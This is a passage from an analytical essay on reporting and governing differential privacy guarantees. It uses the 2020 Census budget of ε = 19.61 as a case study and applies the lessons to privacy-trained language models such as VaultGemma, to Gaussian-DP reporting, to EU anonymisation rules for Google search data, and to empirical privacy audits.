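Brown and colleagues make the argument about units but reject the conclusion. They propose instead that developers train public models only on text that its authors intended for the public. A filter that recognises a number written in digits may miss one written in words, and it can't detect that Bob's question about custody reveals Alice's divorce. Removing exact copies leaves passages that contain the same secret in different words. Training only on text intended for the public would avoid many of these problems, but it would exclude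 much of the web, and developers would struggle to establish what each author intended.

Filtering and removing duplicates work better alongside differential privacy than in place of it. Differential privacy protects unusual text that no filter recognises, while removing duplicates helps with repeated text, where the guarantee is weakest. If a developer reduces seven copies of a document to one, the guarantee for a passage in it improves from ε = 14 to ε = 2 with no extra noise. Google's sampling instead repeated some documents because of the quality of their sources.

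Recommendations for ε have barely changed since 2023. The later guide, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, published in a journal in July 2026, keeps the same three tiers for synthetic data. Ponomareva and colleagues are blunter there about values above 10, calling the guarantee on its own "vacuous". They also say that a guarantee for single examples has little meaning in most real applications, and that low values of ε are not yet practical when training large models on text or images.

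Privacy guarantees have tightened more for small models. In 2023, the only public guarantees that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of for models in use were those for Google's keyboards. These began at ε = 8.9, and the best had fallen to just below 1 by late 2024. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is not comparable progress, because it covers only individual sequences.

### A counterpart to demonstration data

The Census Bureau let users try its algorithm on 2010 records before it set the privacy budget. For a language model, the closest counterpart would be a set of trial models, trained on data that the developer could publish or share with researchers. Some would be trained without noise and the others with different values of ε and different privacy units, with everything else the same. Doctors, translators or speakers of a minority language could then test how much each setting affected their own work.

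VaultGemma partly serves this purpose. Anyone can download it, and Diwan and colleagues could test it without Google's help. But Google didn't release an otherwise identical model trained without noise, so outsiders can't measure exactly what the noise changed. They also can't count how often a passage appeared in the training data, because the data are secret.

The main obstacle is the cost of training. The Bureau ran its algorithm more than 600 times while searching for a privacy budget, and no developer could train a full-sized model that often. Small trial models would be cheaper, and scaling laws can predict how well a larger model would do on average. But average performance doesn't reveal some problems, such as the false statements that Ramesh and colleagues found in private models, so the developer would probably need at least one pair of larger models as a check.

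The trial data would also have to resemble the private data, because results from Wikipedia articles might be a poor guide to a model for hospital notes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest testing private training on sensitive datasets already released for research, such as medical records and emails.

Trial models could also show how many copies of a secret it takes before a model reveals it, which the Bureau's demonstration data could not. Researchers already measure leakage by planting artificial examples in training data, and newer methods need only one training run. A developer could plant invented secrets once, twice, seven times and fifty times, with some copies reworded, and publish the list. Outsiders could then test for leaks while the developer could still change the unit or ε.

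## Communicating a guarantee: what ε = 19.61 did and did not say

In June 2021 the Census Bureau announced a privacy budget of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting tables. Read literally, this allows one person's record to change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. An attacker who started from even odds about some fact could end up 99.9999997 per cent certain of it. Terada and colleagues write that people questioned whether the protection was adequate. Such questions were inevitable, because a limit that high rules out almost nothing. The Bureau's noise protected people considerably better than the limit guaranteed, but nobody could tell how much better from the announced ε alone.

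### What the announced figure implied

JASON's *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), which the Bureau commissioned, works out what each budget meant for an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An attacker who guessed at random would also have a true positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Budget | ε | Highest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
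| Test in Providence, Rhode Island, 2018 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| Demonstration data, September 2020 | 4.5 | 90.0% |
| Demonstration data, October 2019 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Production, June 2021 | 19.61 | 99.9999997% |

JASON wrote that, at the production setting, the formal guarantees "provide little guaranteed uncertainty". It knew that the calculation exaggerated the danger, but it knew of no precise method, and the lowest rate it found using other conversions of the same budget was still 99.7 per cent. It also noted that the Bureau's public materials on the budget left out ρ, the parameter the Bureau had used to set the budget.

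Even JASON, a panel of scientists, misread δ (which the Bureau had set at 10⁻¹⁰) as the chance that the ε limit fails. Kifer and colleagues warn against this misreading and add that the correct interpretations are hard to explain to policymakers. The public should not be expected to interpret δ correctly when a scientific panel did not.

### Why the real limit was lower

The Bureau announced one (ε, δ) pair, which is a single point on the curve that ρ describes. Kifer and colleagues compare this to studying an elephant by one hair of its tail. Someone who knows only the pair has to allow for the worst procedure that satisfies it, such as one that uses the entire privacy budget to expose one person. The TopDown Algorithm instead spread its budget over many queries and added Gaussian noise to each answer.

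With such noise, an output's privacy loss (the logarithm of the probability ratio that ε is supposed to cap) also follows a bell curve. For the person whose record affects the most queries, its mean is ρ and its standard deviation is √(2ρ). Here ρ is 2.63 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so a typical output has a ratio of about 14. The announced figure of 19.61 is 7.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a loss that large would occur less than once in ten trillion runs.

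The same standard deviation, √(2ρ), is the parameter μ of Gaussian differential privacy. It gives the attacker's best true positive rate directly:

true positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. Adding 2.29 gives roughly −0.03, and 49 per cent of the curve lies below that. Kifer and colleagues got the same answer by simulating the Bureau's whole-number noise a million times for each of two possible datasets.

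Terada and colleagues translate such limits back to the familiar scale. Their equivalent ε is the smallest ε, with δ = 0, that would give the same limit on an attacker at a stated false positive rate:

equivalent ε = the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR))

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The next table gives results first for any procedure with ρ = 2.63 and then for bell-curve noise like the Bureau's.

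| False positive rate | True positive rate, from the announced pair | True positive rate, from ρ alone | Equivalent ε | True positive rate, bell-curve noise | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9999% | 70% | 4.25 | 49% | 3.89 |
| 5% | over 99.9999% | 95% | 2.94 | 74% | 2.70 |
| 10% | over 99.9999% | 96% | 3.18 | 84% | 2.13 |

At 1 per cent, for example, the limit from ρ alone is 0.698, and ln(0.698/0.01) = 4.25. The equivalent rises again between 5 and 10 per cent because the other logarithm becomes the larger. The Bureau's budget document gives a combined figure of 17.44, but using it instead of 19.61 would hardly have helped, because the attacker's limit would still be within three parts in a hundred million of certainty.

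These results correct an exaggeration, but they don't make the guarantee strong. An attacker who detects half of the targets while wrongly accusing only one person in a hundred is very effective. The attacker in this test, though, knows every other record in the census, which no real attacker does. The equivalent value of 4.25 matches the limit only at the stated false positive rate, so it is not a guarantee of ε = 4.25.

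The test is also about telling two completely different records apart, while many attackers try to learn less than that. Suppose the attacker already knows everything about a person, including the block group, except which of two blocks in it the person lives in. Only the block-level counts depend on the answer, and DSEP gave them a ρ of about 0.10. That makes μ about 0.45, so an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent has a true positive rate of at most 3 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for completely different records. Kifer and colleagues call it a common mistake to think that only one coarse guarantee, summed up in a single number, is possible.

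According to Kifer and colleagues, the Bureau's staff based their recommendations on what different values of ρ would mean for an attacker, rather than on ε = 19.61, and worked out the tighter limits afterwards. The public got only ε = 19.61, the least informative of these figures.

### The later tables

Researchers have also reassessed the budget of the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which the Bureau set separately. Gomez and colleagues analysed the allocation that the Bureau released in August 2022 and obtained μ = 2.702. By the formula above, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent could then reach

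Φ(−2.326 + 2.702) = Φ(0.376) ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent. This is not a correction of the 49 per cent, because it concerns different tables with a different budget.

Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, calculated the file's exact privacy loss for its persons budget of ρ = 4.96. They found that the Bureau could have cut the variance of the noise by 15 to 25 per cent without weakening the guarantee, reducing typical errors in the noisy measurements by 8 to 13 per cent. An imprecise account of privacy therefore reduces accuracy as well as public confidence. The Bureau could not have used this method at the time. An earlier technique needed about 1,000 hours of processor time for one allocation, and the file requires 946 such calculations, each of which takes half an hour with the new method.

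The two studies' figures also don't quite match. Bell-curve noise with ρ = 4.96 would have μ = √(2 × 4.96) = 3.15, not 2.702. Different definitions of neighbouring datasets may partly explain the gap. Gomez and colleagues replicated an earlier study, and Su and colleagues write that earlier methods compared datasets with and without a record, while the Bureau's guarantee covers replacing a record. Readers need to know which definition was used to interpret a value of μ, just as they do for ε.

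### What no version of the number covered

Even a better summary of ρ would have left out several things. The Bureau sometimes called the redistricting budget "global", which JASON thought potentially misleading because later tables would draw on the same records. For the finished tables, Terada and colleagues apply the guarantee only to pairs of datasets with the same invariants. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) accordingly points out that the system is not differentially private from end to end.

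The values of ε, ρ and μ also don't give the chance that a real attack will succeed. JASON reports that the Bureau ran its re-identification attack on trial data with ε = 16 and correctly identified 8.2 per cent of people, compared with 17 per cent without the noise. Most people would find those percentages easier to grasp than a privacy budget, but they cover only one attack, by an attacker who did not try to adapt to the noise. A cleverer attacker might do better. JASON wanted the Bureau to set standards for acceptable risk and publish more such experiments, for example on how often an attacker could infer the race of people unlike their neighbours.

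People also could not use the figure to work out how accurate their own town's count was, because that depended on how the Bureau divided the privacy budget.

### Four ways to report a guarantee for a model

Model developers, too, usually report ε at a fixed δ, which can mislead even specialists. Suppose two models are trained on different datasets, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If both guarantees come from Gaussian noise, the first model is slightly more private, though most readers would pick the second. Gomez and colleagues calculate that μ is 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second. An attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent could detect at most 14.3 per cent of records from the first model and 15.5 per cent from the second.

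The same mechanism satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and ε falls as δ rises. Developers often choose δ according to the size of their dataset, so values of ε from different projects are rarely comparable. A developer could also raise δ just to report a smaller ε.

| What the developer reports | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ε at a fixed δ | Familiar, and most existing guidance uses it | Can greatly exaggerate what an attacker could do, and depends on the choice of δ |
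| μ | One number that gives a limit at every false positive rate | Unfamiliar, and fits some methods badly |
| Equivalent ε | Familiar scale, and loses nothing at the stated false positive rate | Changes with that rate, and cannot be added up over releases |
| The full curve | Complete | Hard to compare or explain |

The case for μ is that it fits DP-SGD well. Kulynych reports that for one image classifier, the misfit with the exact curve was 0.1 per cent for μ and 21 per cent for a single (ε, δ) pair. Gomez and colleagues suggest accepting μ as a practically complete description if the misfit is below 1 per cent, since μ then overstates the attacker's advantage by at most two percentage points. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) calls μ particularly convenient for auditing models.

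Terada and colleagues object that μ can describe other kinds of noise only loosely. They compare Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance, each added to a single count.

| | Laplace noise | Bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as ε | 1 | 4.49 (at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Reported as μ | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Best true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Best true positive rate at a false positive rate of 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

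The Laplace noise looks far more private than the bell-curve noise when measured by ε, but less private when measured by μ. The Laplace noise protects better against an attacker who must avoid false accusations, and the bell-curve noise protects better against one who can tolerate many, a difference that no single number can express. Terada and colleagues would instead report a range, along with ρ and the definition of neighbours. For the redistricting tables, the range is 2.93 to 4.25 for false positive rates between 1 and 10 per cent.

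Their example is a good argument against using μ everywhere, but a weaker one against using it for language models, because developers who train them privately nearly always use DP-SGD with bell-curve noise. Even then, someone has to check how well μ fits. Gomez and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the misfit stays below 1 per cent if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, but its noise multiplier was only 0.614. Their conversion table would give a μ of about a third for its ε of 2, which may be badly off. Training rarely selects any given sequence, but when it does, the low noise allows a relatively large privacy loss, and a bell curve may describe this pattern poorly. Nobody should therefore convert the figure without running a privacy accountant on the actual settings, although the rule doesn't show that μ fails for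 VaultGemma.

Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, so an organisation that would accept ε = 1 with δ = 0 should aim for μ = 0.2. Where very unlikely events don't matter, they allow ε/3. Both rules are easy to misapply because they are meant for choosing a new budget, not for translating an (ε, δ) pair that a developer has already announced.

For a model trained with DP-SGD, the most useful report would probably give μ with its misfit, the attacker's maximum true positive rate at one or two low false positive rates, and the settings needed to recalculate everything. Readers need the settings to catch mistakes. Gomez and colleagues, for example, give μ = 1.57 for one training run in their text and 1.3 for apparently the same run in a table. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, those values limit the attacker's true positive rate to 61 per cent and 51 per cent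 respectively.

### Users who thought the figures were exact

*Differential Perspectives* (2022), by danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, draws on fieldwork among the people involved to argue that the census dispute was largely about uncertainty and trust. The Census Bureau had always published its imperfect figures as plain whole numbers, and many users had come to treat them as exact. Differential privacy made it obvious that they were not, which weakened people's trust in the data and in the Bureau. The two researchers doubt that technical fixes or clearer explanations alone could restore that trust.

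JASON praised the Bureau's openness, but found that the Bureau had struggled to convince users that it had balanced privacy and accuracy well. It thought the tables themselves were the Bureau's most important form of communication, and these still looked exact. Removing negative counts hid the noise from anyone who had not read the documentation. JASON conceded that a block with minus 2 residents would have puzzled people, but it would also have shown them that the figure was an estimate. JASON advised the Bureau to attach a measure of uncertainty to its figures and not to withhold useful information just because some users might misunderstand it.

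The Census Bureau relied more on explanation. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation, spent three years writing a handbook and a series of briefs with Census Bureau staff, according to its *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census*. One brief from the U.S. Census Bureau describes noise as "small random additions or subtractions", which is fair for a county but not for a typical block. The brief also presents formal privacy as a way to quantify the disclosure risk of every published statistic, but JASON had concluded that the effect of the Census Bureau's chosen settings on disclosure risk was not well quantified. The Census Bureau could quantify a limit on privacy loss, which readers could easily mistake for a measure of disclosure risk.

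### What experiments show about explaining privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* (2021). Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy limits, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But organisations' descriptions of it at the time created haphazard expectations, which could be wrong for a particular system. The protection depends heavily on where the noise is added. Some systems add it on a person's phone, so the company never receives the true data. The Census Bureau, or a company that runs DP-SGD on its own servers, holds the original records and adds noise later. "We add noise to protect your data" is true of both, but it may lead people to think that nobody at the company can read what they wrote.

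In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways of explaining ε with 963 people. Two explanations gave odds, and another showed examples of noisy results. The odds worked better than both the examples and a typical description that leaves ε out. People who received information about ε were also more willing to share their data than those who read the typical description, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened. An organisation with a strong guarantee therefore has little reason to hide ε from its users, while one with a weak guarantee has more to lose by disclosing it.

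Franzen and colleagues had a less encouraging result in *Am I Private and If So, How Many?* (2022), which tested 343 participants on formats that doctors use to explain medical risks. The formats conveyed the facts about as well as the usual wording without numbers, but left people less sure that they had understood. With several of the formats, and with the usual wording, people who were less comfortable with numbers tended to overestimate their understanding. In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that labels listing the practical consequences, in the style of a nutrition label, were a promising way to give people accurate expectations, but that explaining how the method works was not enough by itself.

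All these experiments were about decisions about sharing data, not language models, so they are only a rough guide for a developer. Still, their results support giving odds rather than ε, and stating consequences rather than describing the method.

### What a developer should tell people

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' messages with μ = 1 for each patient. Gomez and colleagues point out that the formula for true positive rates also limits attacks that try to infer a fact or reconstruct a record, with the attacker's earlier chance of success in place of the false positive rate. The hospital could tell its patients:

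> We trained this model on messages that patients sent us. If someone who knows everything else in our data has a 10 in 100 chance of guessing your diagnosis, using the model could raise that chance to at most 39 in 100. This limit covers all the messages you sent, but not what other people wrote about you or the web text the model learned from earlier. Our staff can still read the original messages. The model makes more mistakes about rare illnesses than one trained without this protection.

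The 39 comes from Φ(−1.28 + 1) = 0.39. Some patients may reasonably find it alarmingly high, since μ = 1 is a moderate guarantee. The hospital could lower it to 22 by halving μ, but would lose some accuracy.

Stating a guarantee's unit and exclusions matters at least as much as stating the value of ε. An accurate short description of VaultGemma would be that Google limited what the model could learn from any one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Someone whose address appears on fifty web pages could easily take "a private model" to mean more than that.

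Calling a model or the census "private" also risks confusing privacy with confidentiality. Kifer and colleagues define privacy as a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, and confidentiality as an organisation's ability to keep the information it has collected from getting out. Computer scientists often say privacy when they mean confidentiality, as they do in the term "differential privacy". A developer who collects people's messages without asking and then trains on them with a very small ε has protected their confidentiality but given them no control over the use of their messages. "Trained with differential privacy", followed by whose data and which unit, is clumsier than "private" but doesn't claim more than the mathematics guarantees.

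The developer should tell users just as specifically how much accuracy the model lost. An average test score would have the same problem as the Bureau's 19.61, because a doctor can't tell from it whether the model is reliable on a particular disease. JASON wanted the Bureau to attach margins of error to its figures. A developer can't do that for every sentence a model writes, but it can say which subjects and groups of users it tested, how much worse the private model did on each, and which it did not test.

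## Governing a guarantee: who decides, who checks and who can undo it

Even if a hospital clearly explains a privacy guarantee of μ = 1 to its patients, it has still chosen that number for them. In the census dispute, people objected to who made the choice as well as how the Bureau explained it. The 2026 order then took much of the choice away from the Bureau.

### Who should choose the budget

Technical staff and a committee of career officials know what a given ρ does to a table. DSEP, which set the 2020 budget, could draw on hundreds of trial runs and respond within weeks when users found errors. Career officials also usually stay when administrations change. In the subtitle of *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), a book about these civil servants, danah boyd credits them with saving the census. Hardy's *Counted* (2026) describes them as working "increasingly under duress".

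Technical knowledge doesn't show how much privacy people should give up for better data. The Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP) had no measure of what the public wanted, and nobody outside the Bureau had to approve its privacy budget. Some of the scientists who made the case for differential privacy also ran the attack that justified it and designed the system. They published their work, but a committee that relies on such advice can't easily tell when the advice is wrong.

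The Commerce Department has a better claim to decide than its critics tend to admit. Title 13 gives the power to take the census to the Secretary of Commerce, who may delegate it, and the confidentiality rule in section 9 names the Secretary first. How much accuracy to trade for privacy is a question of values, and there is a good democratic argument for leaving it to someone who answers to the president and Congress, since voters have no control over the Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP). Users had also complained about the noise for years, but the Bureau did not abandon it.

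The Department used this authority oddly, though. The order banned a family of methods but didn't specify how much disclosure risk to accept or how accurate block counts must be. Those questions needed a political decision, and the Secretary could have settled either one and left staff to find a method. Instead, the Department overruled its experts on the choice of method, which they understood best.

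In *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families points out that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, while the Bureau had no chief scientist. It also cites a Bureau simulation which found that, without noise, the Bureau could release only 10 per cent of the data it now publishes in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, an economic dataset. A comment period would have let people raise such evidence before the ban.

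PAA and the four organisations that joined its statement argue that the order bypassed federal expertise, outside oversight and public review, and that it conflicts with the president's executive order on "Gold Standard Science", which calls for transparency and unbiased peer review. They want the Department to rescind its order. Failing that, they want it to publish a plan in the Federal Register and ask for public comment before changing any product, which would leave the decision with the Department but make the process public.

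Consulting users worked well for finding mistakes, such as the poor figures for tribal areas, but less well for setting a limit on privacy loss, because the people who commented mostly wanted accuracy. A woman who was the only one aged 30 to 34 in her block had more to lose from a weak guarantee than most commenters, but she probably didn't know about the consultation.

Independent reviewers could judge the privacy budget but not change it. DSEP set the redistricting budget in 2021. The National Academies held workshops where users criticised the trial data, but published its main assessment only in 2023, and JASON's report came in 2022. A body with the power to approve a budget in advance would need a legal mandate and access to confidential data. It could also make mistakes, as JASON did about δ. A more promising arrangement would have accountable officials set the acceptable risk in public,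 staff choose the method, and outsiders test it before release.

### Who decides for a model

The developer of a language model makes all these decisions alone, including whether to use differential privacy. As of late 2026, neither the EU's main data and AI laws nor US federal law requires a formal privacy guarantee for training a model.

The closest thing to a requirement comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which doesn't apply to anonymous data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data,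 or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* lists differential privacy among the suitable techniques, but the test has no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

A strong formal guarantee for each user could be good evidence under this test, but one for each sequence would be much weaker evidence. A regulator would therefore need to check whether the guarantee covers users or sequences before looking at ε, and would also want extraction tests on repeated text.

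The Board has since moved towards judging anonymity by who holds the data. On 7 July 2026 it adopted draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that they follow a ruling of the EU's highest court, and that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. If regulators apply this to models, they might distinguish between a model that people can only query and one that anyone can download and inspect. Differential privacy's limit, by contrast, holds whoever has the model.

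The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but they can meet all of these requirements without choosing an ε.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Under the federal health privacy rules, a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier or if an expert finds the risk of identification very small. The expert may rely on differential privacy but doesn't have to. In 2024 California amended its privacy law to make clear that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about privacy. This gives developers an awkward incentive not to announce a guarantee,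 because announcing ε = 2 and getting it wrong carries a legal risk.

### A regulator designs the anonymisation

The European Commission has gone much further in one case, under competition law. Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search and click data with rival search engines after anonymising searchers' personal data. Rivals want to learn from rare searches, which are also the most likely to reveal who made them.

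Google's first dataset, from March 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which covers the Commission's decision, reports that Google's thresholds removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries. Only one company licensed the dataset, and it acquired only a small sample. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do, and on 16 July it adopted its own method.

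| | Google's dataset | Commission's draft, April 2026 | Final decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the query | 30 users typed the same text | About 50 users searched for each part of it | About 50 users searched for each part of it |
| Smallest group for location and device details | 5 users who saw the same result | 50 users | 1,000 users |
| Finest location | Country | Area of at least 3 km² with at least 1,000 signed-in users | Region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |

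Under the final method, Google first removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, so that rivals can't easily link one person's searches. It then splits each query into names, addresses, numbers and single words, and drops the query if any part is too rare. This rule removes only 10 to 20 per cent of unique queries. Google also drops the longest 5 per cent in each language. Finally, it checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same language, location and type of device. If not, it replaces the region with the country, and drops the query if that group is still too small. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95 per cent of users are in groups of at least 29,000.

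Contracts cover the remaining risk. A rival must keep the data in a separate computing environment, must not try to identify anyone, and must delete the data after 13 months. Independent auditors check the rival's safeguards before it gets access, again within six months, and then every year.

Desfontaines, who had criticised the American ban on noise, was the Commission's paid adviser. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, he writes that a formal guarantee against any attacker would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility for this use case". Under such a guarantee, Google could hardly ever publish a query that only one person had typed, and about 15 per cent of the queries it receives each day are new.

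The Commission instead considered the technical protection too weak if an attacker could do any of the following:

- pick a person and, with significant probability, find some of that person's searches with high certainty
- pick a random search and, with significant probability, identify who made it with high certainty
- identify a large number of people with high certainty by reasonably simple methods

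These criteria are easier to understand than ε, but "significant", "high" and "large" have no stated values. The method also has nothing like a privacy budget to add up the risk as Google releases new data every day.

In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the April draft for relying on rules of thumb. The draft required a check that each part of a query was common, but not a count of how many people had submitted that exact query with the same location and device. The words in "knee surgery while pregnant Galway" are common, but perhaps only one person has ever searched for the whole phrase. They preferred k-anonymity for whole records, a rule that an auditor could check. It requires at least k people to share every published record, so a random guess at who made it has at most a 1-in-k chance of being right. They also questioned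 why the Commission had chosen a threshold of 50 people when the European Medicines Agency accepts k = 11 for medical data.

Their proposal would have denied rivals much of what they wanted, because between 80 and 90 per cent of queries over 13 months were each made by only one user. Lison and colleagues would alter rare queries instead of deleting them. Google suggested something similar in May, replacing each rare query with the closest common one. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10 per cent of unique queries would keep their original wording.

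A unique query also need not identify anyone, as Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* argues. A search for an obscure chess opening may be unique without hinting at who made it. But this argument doesn't cover the pregnant patient in Galway, whose neighbours might recognise her. The final decision put her in a much larger group. Even so, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that unique combinations of common words can still get through, and doubts whether the method meets the GDPR's standard.

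Google said its security team had linked searches to named people in under two hours. But according to the decision, the testing lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers as well as outside experts, and none of the examples met the Commission's three criteria. Google had looked for the worst cases, while the Commission had asked how well an attacker would do against a chosen person, a random search or a large number of users. The dispute over the census reconstruction attack was about a similar choice between average and worst-case risk. A formal guarantee covers the worst case, but for the search data that would have meant publishing very little.

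Google had an obvious interest in finding the method unsafe. It contacted more than 60 outside parties about the Commission's consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. Its tests were still useful, and after seeing them the Commission removed all links to advertisers, enlarged the regions and raised the threshold for location and device details. Google also found a mistake in a test report by the Commission's experts. The report gave a 20 per cent chance of correctly linking one person's searches when the queries were very similar and came from groups of 5,000, but the correct figure was about 50 per cent.

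In June, Google proposed 60 days of further work with an advisory privacy panel, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the law gave it only six months to decide. The evidence about the method therefore comes largely from tests by Google, which opposed it, and by experts working for the Commission, which wrote it.

Rivals may use the data to train models that find and rank web pages, but not the general-purpose language model behind a chatbot. Before deploying any model trained on the data, they must test that it doesn't reproduce passages that could identify someone. Even where a regulator wrote detailed rules about memorisation, it required tests rather than a formal guarantee.

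### How outsiders can check a guarantee

NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, Special Publication 800-226 (2025), arrange what to check as a pyramid. The value of ε and the privacy unit are at the top and depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms, secure computers and limits on who can see the original data. They also list common mistakes, which they call privacy hazards. The guidelines are advice, so a developer can ignore them or claim to follow them without anyone's approval.

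In *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no shared way of choosing ε. They proposed a public registry of organisations' choices and the reasons for them. Desfontaines maintains a partial version, a list of real-world uses with their parameters. Such a list lets people compare claims and puts some pressure on organisations with weak guarantees. But organisations choose what to disclose, and an entry shows only what a developer says it did.

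Published code and settings allow a stronger check. Because the Census Bureau released both, outsiders could trace the origin of ε = 19.61, calculate tighter limits and show that less noise would have given the same protection. But an agency can withdraw what it has published. The Georgetown center reports that the Bureau took down several web pages and working papers about noise after the 2026 order and later restored some. For VaultGemma, anyone can recalculate ε from the published settings but has to trust that Google used them in training.

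An empirical audit tests what the software actually does. The auditor plants a record in the training data, trains the model many times with and without it, and tries to tell the two sets of models apart. When δ is zero,

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1. The auditor trains 1,000 small models with the planted record and 1,000 without it. The attack detects the record in 200 of the first set and wrongly reports it in 20 of the second. That gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.3, or about 1.7 after allowing for sampling error, so the claim is false. If the attack had detected the record in only 24 of the first set, the bound would be 0.18. That would not prove that ε is 0.18, because a better attack might give a much higher bound.

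Audits can show that a guarantee is false but can't show that it is true. Privacy accountants calculate an upper limit on privacy loss, which no attack can exceed if the software follows the stated procedure. Gomez and colleagues note that audit estimates nearly reach this limit when the auditor can choose the entire training set, even a very unnatural one. If a well-designed audit of this kind falls far below the limit for DP-SGD, the cause is therefore more likely to be a weak attack than a loose calculation. Attacks usually do worse on ordinary training data, so finding little leakage there is weaker evidence that the guarantee holds.

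An audit that plants one copy of a record also can't show whether the developer chose a sensible privacy unit, left other datasets outside the guarantee or trained an earlier model on the same text without noise. The yearly audits in the Google case cover contracts, security controls and plans for using the data, all of which an accountant can approve without trying to identify anyone.

Checks by outsiders have found serious errors:

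- In 2017, Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the code in Apple's Mac operating system. Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but a user's total could reach 16 in a day, and the allowance was renewed daily. Apple disputed the way they had added up the losses.
- In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited research software for private training. It claimed ε = 0.21, but their attack showed that the true value was at least 2.79.
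- In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that the way computers round decimal numbers can reveal the true answer behind Laplace noise. The Census Bureau's whole-number noise avoids this problem.
- Desfontaines reports that a new auditing method found a number of bugs in differential privacy libraries, the ready-made software that many developers use.

In the Apple case, the software worked as designed, but the privacy loss stated for each piece of data was a poor guide to a user's total loss. An audit of a single submission would have missed this. The other errors were in software or arithmetic, and a correct proof on paper did not protect against them. Checking a guarantee therefore requires both attacking the software and examining what the guarantee covers.

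### Undoing a decision

The Commission must evaluate the measures in its search data decision within two years and can reopen the case sooner if important facts change, for example because independent tests show that the anonymisation has failed. Google challenged the decision in court on 29 September 2026 and asked the court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports the company's argument that the rules lack adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent.

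The Commerce Department's order is formally easier to reverse, since a later Secretary could withdraw it as quickly as it took effect. It is therefore a weak basis for census planning, which takes a decade. A developer's guarantee is even weaker. If Google stopped advertising its guarantee, it could train its next keyboard model without noise, and no law would require it to explain the change or tell the people whose typing it used.

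No later decision can take back what is already public. If the Bureau publishes tables in 2031 that turn out to expose people, a new Secretary can restore noise for later tables, but attackers will still have the old ones. Nor can a developer recall a model that people have downloaded. The Commission limits this problem by giving the data only to companies that must delete it after 13 months. Neither a national census nor an openly released model can be restricted in this way.

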